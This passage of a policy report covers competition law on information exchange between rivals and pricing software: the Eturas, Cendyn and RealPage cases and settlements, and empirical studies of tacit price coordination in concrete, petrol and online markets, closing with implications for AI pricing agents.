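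The court found that the CNMC had not shown how the market would have developed without the data. The CNMC blamed the data for a decline in competition from 2008, although Logista had supplied them since the late 1990s. Some of the alleged effects continued after manufacturers lost access, and they did not appear in other tobacco products covered by the same service. The court also doubted that data on daily deliveries by province, which it considered mainly logistical, revealed much about how the manufacturers competed.

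These last doubts are debatable, because economic theory suggests that sales data are useful for monitoring a cartel. The objections about timing are harder to answer, because an economist would also look for another explanation if an effect persisted after its supposed cause had gone. Researchers who test AI agents have an advantage, since they can run the same market with and without an exchange of information.

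Hungary's competition authority lost a case in a similar way. It had objected to BankAdat, a database through which 38 banks and other financial institutions shared figures on quantities, costs, demand and profit. The authority considered the potential effects but did no counterfactual analysis, and the courts set its decision aside. In its summary for the OECD, Hungary compares the case with the Portuguese one. The information was similar, but Portugal's authority alleged a restriction by object and the Court of Justice accepted that approach. The legal category an authority chooses can therefore decide a case before anyone looks at the market data.

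### The American rule of reason

US courts generally judge a standalone exchange of information between competitors under the rule of reason. Whoever brings the case must show, from the facts of the particular market, that the exchange tends to harm competition. The Supreme Court explained in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that this approach is used because exchanges of price data can make markets more efficient as well as less competitive. An exchange may still help prove a price-fixing agreement, which courts condemn per se.

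The Justice Department accepts this framework but has argued that sharing information can violate section 1 of the Sherman Act even if nobody agreed to fix prices. It made this argument in statements filed in private lawsuits over pork in 2024 and frozen potatoes in 2026. Judges may find such statements persuasive, but they don't have to follow them.

The department's own case against Agri Stats, a data company, began in 2023. It alleged that meat processors exchanged current and detailed figures on prices, output and costs through the company's reports, and that they used the reports to find opportunities to raise prices and to hold back supply. A European authority would not have had to prove the exchange's effects on competition if it had established a restriction by object. Under a settlement proposed in May 2026, which still needed a court's approval, Agri Stats would stop providing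 pricing data and reporting individual companies' private figures. It would also have to offer most of its remaining information to anyone in the United States, including the processors' customers.

Restriction by object and per se illegality differ slightly. Once a US court has classified conduct as price fixing, for example, it condemns the conduct almost automatically. A European authority must first examine the content, aims and context of an exchange, as the CMA did with nortriptyline. The firms can then still claim the exemption under Article 101, though the EU wrote in a submission to the OECD that restrictions by object are unlikely to qualify.

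Some countries, including South Korea and Mexico, have written information exchange into their statutes. South Korea did so in 2020, after its Supreme Court ruled in a 2015 case about instant noodles that an exchange alone does not prove a cartel and that the authority must also prove an agreement. The Korea Fair Trade Commission first used the new provision against four banks. They had exchanged their loan-to-value ratios, which determine how much a bank will lend against a property, and each then kept its own ratios close to the average. The commission fined them about 270 billion won in total, and they have appealed. Mexico added information exchange to its law on cartels in 2025. Before then, an exchange mattered only if its object or effect was a classic form of collusion such as price fixing. By May 2026 the Mexican authority had not applied the new rule.

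### Information that a joint project needs

The law treats an exchange more leniently when it is part of lawful cooperation, such as joint research, joint purchasing or the development of a technical standard, because competitors can't run a joint project without knowing something about each other. Under EU law, the exchange falls outside the prohibition if the project itself does and the exchange is both objectively necessary to carry out the project and proportionate to its aims. US, Canadian and Japanese authorities have also issued guidance on collaboration between competitors, though the details differ.

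The OECD gives the example of a joint venture whose partners need to share some cost information to price its products. They don't need to disclose how they price other products in unrelated markets. If they do, the venture doesn't protect that part of the exchange, and the competition authority assesses it as it would any other contact between competitors. The firms have to show that the venture needed the information, not just that they shared it while working together.

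Austria's Cartel Court has fined firms for exchanging more information than their joint project required. The firms had formed a consortium to bid for a contract, which can be lawful.

The two sellers who share delivery vans would face the same test. Whoever plans the routes must know how many units each seller wants to move, from where and on what day, but the other seller doesn't need to know this. The sellers could give their orders to an independent haulier, or to what competition lawyers call a clean team, a small group that has no role in sales and may not pass the figures on. Each seller would then learn only when its own van will arrive and what it owes. Sharing next month's production target would fail the test if the haulier plans routes a day ahead. A monthly report showing each seller's total shipments would also fail, even if it came from a genuine delivery scheme.

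Whether sharing information is necessary depends on who receives it as well as on what it contains. Proportionality also depends on how detailed and how old the information is, and on how often it is shared. If weekly totals are enough to settle a bill, for example, daily figures for each customer are excessive. Authorities often recommend aggregating data, delaying its release and limiting access to raw data, but these safeguards don't make an exchange lawful if sensitive information still reaches competitors.

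An exchange may also harm competitors left out of it. The members of Insurance Ireland, an industry association, pooled data on car insurance claims, which helped them detect fraud. They accounted for 98% of the market, so an insurer without access was at a serious disadvantage. Authorities wanted less sharing in most of the other cases, but here the remedy was to widen it. In 2022 the European Commission accepted the association's commitments to make access transparent and non-discriminatory.

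### Safe harbours and case-by-case judgment

In policy statements on health care issued in 1996, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and wages, which they would not normally challenge if certain conditions were met. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. At least five providers had to contribute to each published statistic, none could account for more than 25% of it, and recipients had to be unable to work out any one provider's figures. US firms in health care and other industries relied on these conditions for many years.

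The conditions are easy to check in advance. Norway's three grocery chains, for instance, could never have met the requirement for five contributors. But firms could satisfy every condition in a market where the data helped them collude. In the two-seller market, patient sellers can sustain collusion even when detection takes much longer than three months, and in Awaya and Krishna's model, industry totals can be enough to reveal that somebody has cheated.

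The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC withdrew them later that year. The agencies called them too permissive about information sharing. Doha Mekki, a senior Justice Department official, had argued in a speech the week of her department's withdrawal that algorithms can use old and aggregated data to work out a competitor's strategy. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. They opened a public consultation on new guidance in February 2026. In June, guidance still appeared to be in preparation, according to a submission to the OECD by BIAC, which represents business there.

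BIAC argues that the withdrawals removed the old protections without replacing them with anything useful. A company that wants to compare its costs with the industry's now has to judge whether the data are too recent, too detailed or too revealing in its market. BIAC expects cautious firms to give up exchanges that would have helped their customers. It has similar complaints about restrictions by object, saying that firms often find the presumptions impossible to rebut and that authorities may extend them to new subjects, such as pay.

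BIAC proposes safe harbours that would give firms fixed rules on what is allowed, while authorities would have to prove effects case by case in most prosecutions. This would suit business, but the Spanish and Hungarian cases suggest that authorities would lose some cases for lack of proof even if the exchange had done harm. The legal scholars Peter Carstensen and Annkathrin Marschall instead want US courts to presume that an agreement between rivals to exchange competitively sensitive information is illegal.

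Any fixed limit on the age of data will be too strict for some markets and too lenient for others. The EU's 2010 guidelines treated individual data as historic after a year. Under the 2023 guidelines that replaced them, there is no fixed period, and the answer depends on how often firms in the industry negotiate prices. Data might count as historic if their age is several times the average length of a contract. Three-month-old prices are out of date in a petrol market where stations change them daily, but may still be current where firms sign annual contracts.

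The harm a strict rule does also depends on what it forbids. The OECD notes that the usual benefits of sharing information don't typically require detailed, forward-looking data about individual firms, so a near-automatic ban on telling a rival one's future prices should deter little useful sharing. BIAC's complaint is stronger for old or aggregated data, which firms often have good reasons to compare and which support collusion only in some markets.

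The lack of clear limits is harder to deal with when software shares the information. If a company is unsure about sharing a spreadsheet, it can ask its lawyers first, but an agent that sends thousands of messages a day needs its limits set before it starts.

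## Legal decisions on pricing software

Courts and competition authorities have already had to set such limits for pricing software. Two hotels that never speak to each other might still collude through a hub, such as a software company that receives both hotels' bookings and recommends a price to each. US lawyers call the hotels the spokes and an agreement between them the rim. Without a rim, each hotel has only a contract with a supplier, which is usually lawful. Much of the litigation is therefore about what counts as evidence of a rim.

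### A message in a Lithuanian booking system

Eturas ran an online booking system that Lithuanian travel agencies used to sell package holidays on their own websites. On 25 August 2009 its director sent at least one agency an email headed "Vote", asking whether to cut the online discount from 4% to between 1% and 3%. Two days later, at 12:20 pm, the system's administrator sent a message to at least two agencies' mailboxes in the system, announcing that the system would automatically reduce any discount above 3% to 3% from 2 pm and that this would help to "normalise the conditions of competition". Agencies could still offer bigger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. Most of those that had offered more than 3% cut their discounts to 3%, according to Heinemann and Gebicka.

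Lithuania's Competition Council fined Eturas and the agencies in 2012. Some agencies said they had never read the message, and had kept using the system because no other existed and building their own would have cost too much. The Lithuanian courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance. Its 2016 judgment, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*, made liability depend on whether an agency knew of the message. A court may presume that an agency that knew took part in a concerted practice, even if it never replied or contacted another agency.

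The authority has to prove that knowledge. Proof that a message was sent isn't enough by itself, because firms accused of breaking competition law are presumed innocent. A national court may infer knowledge if other objective evidence supports the inference, but the agency must have a realistic chance to show that it never received the message or didn't look at it. The technical cap doesn't prove participation by itself either.

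An agency that did know of the message could still rebut the presumption in the usual ways. Since the agencies couldn't tell who else had received the message, a clear objection to the administrator could count as public distancing. An agency's conduct could also rebut the presumption, for example if it had systematically given discounts above 3%. The Court of Justice left it to Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court to apply these rules to each agency, which it did later in 2016 (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2017).

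A firm whose AI agent reads everything in its inbox and keeps a log would find it harder to argue that nobody had seen the message. The judgment doesn't settle whether a firm knows whatever its agent has read, because the case involved no such agent.

### Two rulings on the same hotel software

Cendyn supplies hotels with software that recommends room prices at least once a day. Guests sued Cendyn and its clients in two US cities, and two federal appeals courts reached opposite results. Both courts were deciding only whether a lawsuit could go ahead, so they assumed that the guests' allegations were true and made no findings about how the software works.

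In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. The guests first alleged that the hotels had agreed with each other to follow Cendyn's pricing recommendations, but on appeal they dropped that claim and argued only that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, had raised prices. The guests did not allege that Cendyn pooled the hotels' confidential data or used one hotel's data to advise another.

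The court regarded the licences as ordinary purchases. It gave the example of a research firm that tells several hotels their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all start charging for late check-out, but each would still want to win customers from the others. The guests who sued pointed out that Cendyn advertised a 90% acceptance rate for its recommendations. The court answered that a hotel might accept advice out of trust or convenience. It added that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared confidential information among its clients. It also said that hotels that agreed among themselves to follow the advice would break the law even if the advice wasn't binding. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in April 2026.

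The Atlantic City case had the opposite result. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit revived a lawsuit that a district court had dismissed for lack of a rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves. The guests alleged that several casino hotels continuously sent Cendyn their current, non-public prices and occupancy. The software allegedly processed each hotel's data together with its competitors' data and uploaded a recommended price directly to the hotel's system. Staff could override the price, but Cendyn allegedly reserved overrides for "need and extreme circumstances" and scored hotels on how often they used them. The hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations.

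Under US law, similar conduct by competitors doesn't prove an agreement, because they may be reacting to the same conditions. A plaintiff relying on circumstantial evidence must also point to what courts call plus factors, such as a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense in a competitive market, or signs of a traditional conspiracy. The guests cited the casinos' years of financial trouble and the sharing of confidential data. They also quoted a former Cendyn executive who had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce.

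According to the complaint, the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8% between 2017 and 2019, while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25% more. One hotel, the Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, didn't fit the pattern because its prices showed no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose.

The hotels argued that adopting the software at different times over fourteen years suggested they had no joint plan. The Third Circuit replied that the alleged conspiracy consisted of using the software together from 2018 onwards, regardless of when each hotel had first bought it. It also rejected the district court's demand for more detail about how the algorithm exchanged information, since the guests couldn't be expected to explain a company's proprietary software before seeing its records.

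### Why the results differed

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Atlantic City guests pursued the claim that the Las Vegas guests had abandoned, and alleged data pooling, which the Las Vegas guests had not alleged. But the courts also read some similar facts differently. The Ninth Circuit found an innocent explanation for the 90% acceptance rate, whereas the Third Circuit thought the rate supported an inference of agreement. In both cases, hotels had allegedly stopped trying to fill their rooms and started charging higher prices to fewer guests. The Ninth Circuit saw nothing anticompetitive in a firm maximising its profit, but the Third Circuit wrote that it could "think of no other explanation" than collusion.

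That last inference is open to doubt, because a seller may pass up a tempting price cut simply because it expects its rivals to respond. The Third Circuit acknowledged this problem for markets with few sellers. It considered casinos a special case because an empty room also means fewer gamblers, which gives a casino hotel an extra reason to cut prices. This strengthens the guests' argument, but a hotel might also have learned from better forecasts that its rooms had been underpriced.

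The Third Circuit borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the FTC. If a man named Bob isn't allowed to collect confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either. The test is useful when software pools confidential data, but it doesn't cover software that uses none. In Harrington's model of third-party pricing software, for example, the supplier can build in a markup that each client accepts because the software is worth having. If the clients never agree with each other, a court that followed *Gibson* could treat their purchases of the software as ordinary, separate transactions.

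The Atlantic City case now returns to the district court, where the guests will need evidence for their allegations. Its main lesson for designers concerns the use of one client's confidential information to set another client's price, which both courts treated as important and which a software company can control.

### The RealPage settlement

RealPage's software recommends daily rents to landlords across the United States. The Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, alleging that it used competing landlords' confidential data to align their rents. The two sides announced a settlement in November 2025 under which RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

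The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets separate terms for training the pricing software's models and for generating prices with them. When the software generates a price for one owner's building, it may not use non-public data from other owners' buildings, however old the data are. Non-public data include signed rents, private discounts, occupancy and the settings each landlord has chosen in the software.

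The settlement makes an exception for buildings with little history. If the owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use another owner's data until the new building has two years of its own. Those data must come from outside the new building's metropolitan area, and RealPage may not use the same data for different owners' buildings in that area.

During training, a model learns general patterns, such as how likely a tenant is to renew a lease. RealPage may train its models on other owners' non-public data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. The age limit alone would not exclude current rents, because a two-year lease signed 14 months ago shows what a tenant is paying today. RealPage may use other owners' rent data to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer. It may not use them to calculate a market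 rent.

The settlement also generally bars models trained on other owners' data from learning differences between places within the country, although three named models may distinguish between states. One of those three could learn that tenants in Texas renew more often than tenants in Ohio, but not that tenants in one district of Dallas would accept higher rents. Landlords compete locally, so a statewide pattern reveals little about any particular rival.

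By itself, the 12-month limit would be weak protection against patient sellers. The ban on using rivals' data when setting prices probably matters more. Without those data, the software can't detect that the landlord across the road has secretly cut rents, so it can't punish the cut.

Other terms protect each landlord's freedom to set its own price:

- The software may accept its own recommendations automatically only within limits that the landlord has set.
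- If it limits how far a recommendation can move in a day, the limit must be the same for increases and decreases.
- It may not reduce the number of flats a landlord aims to let, apart from rounding.
- RealPage may not discourage landlords from overriding a recommendation, or reward them or its own staff when landlords accept one.

The rule on landlords' occupancy targets matters because software that recommended leaving flats empty could raise rents, much as a monopoly raises prices by selling less.

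RealPage also may not show landlords each other's non-public data in its pricing software, even in aggregated or anonymised form. It may not phone landlords to collect such data for pricing, or host discussions of pricing strategy at its user meetings.

A court-appointed monitor will check RealPage's compliance with the settlement for three years, and the government can extend this by up to 18 months. RealPage pays for the monitor, who may inspect its code and the records of how it trains its models. The monitor reports to the government at least once a year, but tenants won't normally see the reports because the settlement keeps them confidential. If the settlement doesn't fix the problem, the government has five years to ask the court for further measures.

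The Justice Department argued in its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) that the RealPage deal would end practices that align competing landlords' prices. Perlman (2026) reports in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* that a group favouring stronger enforcement criticised the deal, and that the government told the court the deal fully resolved the problem.

The RealPage settlement leaves open at least one route to higher prices, because the software may still use rents that landlords advertise publicly. In the Norwegian grocery case, the authority objected to the rapid collection of public prices. Competitors' prices can also move together because they all use the same model. The settlement addresses one version of this problem. When RealPage creates an artificial demand curve without any transaction data, it may not use the same curve for different owners in one metropolitan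 area.

### Landlords and other data companies

The Justice Department's settlement didn't end every case about RealPage. North Carolina's claims were still active in May 2026, according to WSOC-TV. Several landlords have settled separately. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, Courthouse News Service reported. Another landlord, LivCor, settled with nine states for the same amount, and a judge approved the deal in June, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

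In July 2026 the department proposed a settlement with a third landlord, Willow Bridge. The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) contains some terms that are stricter than RealPage's. Willow Bridge's own pricing software could not use outside landlords' non-public data, however old, even for training. Willow Bridge manages buildings for different owners, and it could not pool their rent or occupancy data to train the software either. It also could not agree with other landlords on which pricing software to use, which would rule out one obvious way to form the rim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

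Despite the strict ban on training data, Willow Bridge may use any product that meets the terms of the RealPage settlement, including RealPage's own. Any other supplier must certify that its product complies with one of the two sets of rules. RealPage's terms could therefore become the industry's working standard, although the department negotiated them with a single company.

Neither settlement gives tenants access to the data, whereas the proposed Agri Stats settlement would give the meat processors' customers access to most of that company's remaining information. Access to the data can help customers bargain, which matters more for a supermarket buying chicken in bulk than for someone renting one flat.

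### New state laws

Settlements bind only the companies that sign them, but in 2025 California and New York passed laws that apply more widely. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, forbids anyone to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. The term covers any method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence a price, and it doesn't exempt public data. The law also forbids coercing someone into adopting the algorithm's price.

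The same law makes it easier to bring a case under California's competition statute. A complaint must make a conspiracy plausible but doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This would help people like the hotel guests, who can see prices but not the software.

New York's law covers only rented homes, but it goes further on agreement. It applies to software that collects rents or similar data from two or more landlords, analyses them and recommends terms. Landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents on such recommendations are treated as having agreed with each other not to compete. The drawback is that the law applies whether or not rents go up, so it could catch a tool that helps landlords fill empty flats at lower rents.

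### High prices without any agreement

These laws still assume that competitors share something, usually a supplier or a set of data. But a seller acting alone can also raise prices by using software that predicts how rivals will respond. The FTC alleged in a 2023 complaint that Amazon had done this with an algorithm called Project Nessie. According to the FTC, the algorithm identified products for which other online shops would match an Amazon price rise, and Amazon then raised those prices and kept them high after the others matched them, earning more than $1 billion extra.

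Amazon replied that the FTC had mischaracterised the tool. It said the tool was meant to stop its price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that it had stopped using it years earlier. A federal judge refused to dismiss the FTC's claim in 2024 but, like the Third Circuit, ruled only on the allegations.

The coffee example from the Norwegian case shows why such predictions are valuable. If rivals match a price rise after either a day or a week, the rise is profitable on average when the chance of a one-day response is above about 43%. A chain that can predict its rivals' responses for each product would raise only the prices that they are likely to match quickly. The rivals need not know that the algorithm exists, and each might only be matching a price it can see.

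The FTC relied on its power to act against unfair methods of competition rather than on section 1 of the Sherman Act, so it didn't have to prove an agreement. Private plaintiffs can't sue under that power, so in such a case customers depend on the FTC's willingness to act.

In the United Kingdom, the CMA can also open a market investigation, which examines how a whole market works rather than whether a particular firm broke the law. In its March 2026 advice on AI and pricing, the CMA notes that it may be able to remedy coordination this way without establishing that the firms reached a common understanding, tacit or explicit. The remedies can change how firms behave in future, but the investigation doesn't lead to fines for past conduct. This suits cases where two algorithms have learned to keep prices high without anyone intending it, but it is less of a deterrent to a firm that expects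 to profit for years before an investigation ends.

### What the UK authority expects of firms

Software makes little legal difference when people have already agreed to collude. In a 2016 case, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's marketplace and had used pricing software to carry out the agreement. The CMA's 2026 advice is more useful than this case for firms that have never contacted a competitor.

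The CMA tells businesses not to let a rival's confidential information influence their prices, even if they never receive the information themselves. A hotel that sees only a recommended price may therefore be breaking the law if it could reasonably expect the recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential data. Suppliers of pricing software can also be liable if they base their recommendations to rival firms on confidential information from each of them.

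The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) suggests that some businesses audit the data that go into a pricing tool and the methods it uses. An ordinary audit may not be enough for a tool built on a language model, because its behaviour can depend on the wording of its instructions. The CMA recommends that businesses consider testing such tools with different prompts and adding explicit constraints against collusion.

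It also encourages firms to come forward. Its leniency policy now covers the exchange of competitively sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and it offers informants up to £250,000 for reporting a cartel. Such reports can be valuable when competitors never meet and the evidence is in a supplier's software. The Lithuanian investigation began with a report from one of the agencies using the booking system, and that agency paid no fine.

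## Price data from markets where rivals gained or lost sight of each other

Informants are rare, so economists usually have to use prices to estimate how much coordination costs buyers. Markets where rivals suddenly gained or lost sight of each other are especially useful, because economists can compare prices before and after the change. Few such studies exist. On pricing software, the Competition and Markets Authority names only two studies that use real-world data, alongside a longer list of theories and simulations.

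### Concrete prices in Denmark

In the early 1990s, a handful of firms in each region of Denmark produced ready-mixed concrete, and they gave many customers secret discounts from their list prices. The Danish competition authority saw this as a sign of weak competition and decided in 1993 to publish what each firm actually charged. According to a working paper by Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, its reports covered two grades of concrete in three regions, with five to seven firms. In their published article, *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997), they found that average prices of the reported grades rose by 15–20% within a year of the first report.

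Once the authority published the discounts, a firm could no longer use them to win customers before its rivals noticed, so it had less reason to offer any. Customers could read the same reports, but knowing what discounts others received is of little use if sellers have stopped giving them. Informing customers as well as competitors therefore doesn't guarantee that customers benefit.

A building boom could also have raised prices. Albæk and colleagues considered an upturn in business and limits on production capacity, and concluded that neither explained much. In a supplement to the article, they found that Aarhus county's share of national unemployment among construction workers fell slightly, which suggests somewhat more building there than elsewhere, but the trend more or less reversed in the third quarter of 1994. Denmark later dropped the publication requirement, according to the OECD.

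### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government unit in real time. Apps and satellite navigation systems pass the prices on to drivers, and rival stations can read them too. Stations could already see each other's prices when advanced pricing software became widely available in 2017, but the software let them respond much faster. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied the software's effect on margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices.

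No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for stations whose pricing had changed abruptly. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of them, explains the method. The researchers measured how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes happened within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes occurred in the summer of 2017.

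Stations also choose whether to adopt the software, and a capable new manager might both buy it and raise margins in other ways. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that a brand's head office might subsidise the software for reasons unrelated to any one station's circumstances. They estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. This estimate would be wrong if head offices changed something else at the same time, such as their general pricing policy.

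Stations with no local competitor gained nothing from adopting the software. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and then by almost 40%. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should also have helped a station with no competitor, or a single adopter facing a rival without it. This pattern suggests that the software raised margins by weakening competition.

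In the 2021 version of the paper, Assad and colleagues classified about 30% of stations as adopters, using three signs instead of four, and estimated an average effect of 9%. How adopters are identified clearly matters, but the result for two-station markets was much the same, an increase of 3.2 cents per litre, or 38%.

In that version, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. By then each station had become more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the software gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable. This is plausible, but the data in the 2021 version end in December 2018, which leaves only about six months of higher margins for stations that adopted in mid-2017.

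One sign of adoption is a faster response to competitors, so the study may show what happens when every station in a market starts reacting quickly, whatever the cause. The Norwegian authority made a similar argument about grocery chains. We can't tell from prices alone whether the software learned to punish rivals or each station stopped making cuts that it expected the others to match.

It is also unknown whether neighbouring stations used the same software. If they did, the supplier might have acted as a hub for collusion, which is easier to challenge under competition law than tacit collusion between separate programs. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software to find out.

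### Petrol retailers in Melbourne

Australia's five largest petrol retailers shared their prices through a company called Informed Sources. Each retailer uploaded the price at each of its stations every 15 or 30 minutes and could see the others' prices, but drivers had no access to the shared data.

The economist David Byrne studied how retailers in Melbourne used this platform between 2007 and 2013. He found that they coordinated without speaking to each other, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*. Coles and BP raised their prices first. Woolworths followed a few hours later and sold more petrol in the meantime, which in effect rewarded it for going along. If Woolworths waited too long, the dominant retailer let prices collapse, once charging less than the wholesale cost for four straight weeks.

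The retailers took about five years to settle on a stable arrangement, including 18 months of disorder in which drivers could save a lot by shopping around. By the end, sales-weighted margins were about 30% higher. Pricing staff set these prices without automated systems. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) reports that a similar change in Perth took three years, during which dominant firms used price leadership and experiments to show the others where prices should go.

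In August 2014 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took Informed Sources and the five retailers to court. It alleged that a retailer could propose a price rise on the platform, watch how its rivals responded, and withdraw the rise or punish them if they didn't follow. The parties settled in December 2015. Coles agreed to leave the platform, and Informed Sources agreed to sell its data to others, such as developers of price-comparison apps. The ACCC called Coles's departure "an extremely positive step" for competition.

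Neither measure worked as intended. Drivers' choice of apps barely changed. When Coles left in April 2016, Informed Sources sent people to record prices at Coles stations, and they soon covered most of those stations once a day. The other four retailers could therefore still see most of Coles's prices, but Coles could no longer see theirs in detail.

Byrne, de Roos and colleagues found in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (2025) that competition weakened after the change. In the 2023 version, they estimate that margins rose by 5.9 cents per litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at its four main rivals. For comparison, tacit coordination in Perth had raised margins by about 3.5 cents.

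### Why ignorance raised prices

The paper explains this result with a model of two stations at opposite ends of a road, with drivers spread evenly between them. Suppose petrol costs each station 100 cents per litre, and driving the whole length of the road costs a driver the equivalent of 8 cents per litre. If one station charges *p* cents, the other earns most by charging (*p* + 108)/2. When they set prices at the same time, both charge 108 cents.

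Suppose the first station sets its price for the day, and the second sees that price before choosing its own. For every cent the first station adds, the second adds half a cent. The first station therefore loses fewer customers when it raises its price than it would if its rival's price were fixed. Its best price is 112, and the second station responds with 110. The table shows each station's profit in cents per litre sold in the whole market.

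| | First station's price | Second station's price | First station's share of sales | First station's profit | Second station's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at the same time | 108 | 108 | 50% | 4 | 4 |
| Second station sees the first's price | 112 | 110 | 37.5% | 4.5 | 6.25 |

If the first station could see the second charging 110 and respond, it would want to cut its own price to 109. The second would then prefer 108.5, and the two prices would fall step by step back to 108. Because the first station can't see the 110 in time, it stays at 112. Not seeing the price effectively commits it to staying out of a price war, so both stations earn more. In the model, this also depends on the second station seeing the first's price, so Informed Sources may have helped to keep prices high by sending people to check on Coles.

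A station would have profited from leaving the platform voluntarily in this model too. But the station that stays informed gains more than the one that leaves, so each would prefer the other to leave.

The way Coles changed its prices fits this explanation. Petrol prices in Melbourne jump every few weeks and then fall as retailers undercut each other. In the first tenth of this cycle, a Coles station cut its price 1.7 times on average before Coles left the platform and 0.5 times afterwards. Its rivals changed their prices as often as before. Margins used to fall to about zero before the next jump, but after Coles left they fell only to about 5.5 cents at Coles and 1.8 cents at its rivals. A general rise in demand would not explain why only Coles became slower to change its prices.

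The researchers estimate that Coles's profits rose by only 4%, because it lost customers, while its rivals' profits rose by 38–77%. Together the retailers earned about A$33 million more a year, or about A$24 for each household with a car. These figures are less certain than the margins because they depend partly on a model of where drivers buy petrol and on a small survey. In that survey, the share of Melbourne respondents who mainly used Coles fell from 44% of 180 people in 2015 to 30% of 165 in 2017.

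Something else might have changed at the same time as the settlement. Coles left the platform nationwide, so prices in Sydney changed similarly and can't serve as an unaffected comparison. Coles's prices also began to differ from its rivals' in March 2016, a month before its contract expired. Byrne and colleagues suggest that Coles may have lost access to the data early, but they hadn't seen the contract. They found no mergers or major oil-price shocks that could explain the change, which lasted through 2018. Three of the five authors had worked on the court case, two for the ACCC and one for 7-Eleven, though the result doesn't reflect well on the ACCC.

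Unlike in Melbourne, margins in the German study didn't rise when only one of two stations adopted the software, even though that station could presumably react faster than its rival, as Melbourne's informed retailers could. This may be because the station without software could still look up its rival's prices at any time, so it had no comparable commitment.

In Byrne's earlier data, margins rose while all the major retailers used the platform, so the Melbourne result doesn't mean that sharing prices had been harmless. In a follow-up paper, *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024) warn that removing just one participant from such a platform may be ineffective. Their early results suggest that leaving more than one firm uninformed could disrupt coordination and benefit consumers, according to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome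 effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026).

### Repricing tools for online sellers

Online sellers can use repricing tools that monitor competitors' prices and adjust their own automatically. A simple tool undercuts the cheapest competitor until it reaches a minimum price set by the seller. This works well against sellers who rarely change their prices, but two such tools quickly drive each other's prices down to their minimums.

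In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff (2025) found that sellers who started using repricing tools cut their prices by about 17%, and that market prices fell by about 10%. The companies selling the tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage competitors to raise theirs. When a seller adopted one in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4%. This rise would almost exactly reverse the 10% fall in market prices if both occurred in the same market.

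Prices under these strategies repeatedly jump and then fall, so a buyer may see fierce undercutting on most days. But in Musolff's model, the average price over a whole cycle is the monopoly price. Such cycles were still rare in the data, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool. Musolff warns that they could become much more common if the available tools stay the same.

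Both this study and the German one show why the length of the observation period matters. Someone who studied only the first effect of repricing tools would have concluded that they were good for buyers, and someone who studied German stations for only a few months after adoption might have found no effect. Unlike in the German case, people designed the resetting strategies deliberately, so an investigator could find the rule in the product without inferring it from prices.

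### From petrol stations to AI agents

Price data can show how much real customers paid, which no simulation of pricing agents can. They also reflect reactions an experimenter might not think to include. A simulation of the Melbourne settlement would probably have removed Coles from the platform and changed nothing else, whereas Informed Sources sent people around the city to replace the missing data. But economists can't observe what prices in Melbourne would have been if Coles had stayed on the platform.

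These effects may differ in size in markets with more sellers, or more varied products, than the petrol and concrete markets. An agent selling consulting services would find it harder to tell whether a rival had undercut it or offered a different service.

None of these studies observed agents built on language models. The German software seems to have needed about a year of experience before margins rose. A language model has already learned about pricing from its training data, so it might begin to coordinate much sooner. It might also behave less predictably, because its principal's instructions can change how it sets prices.

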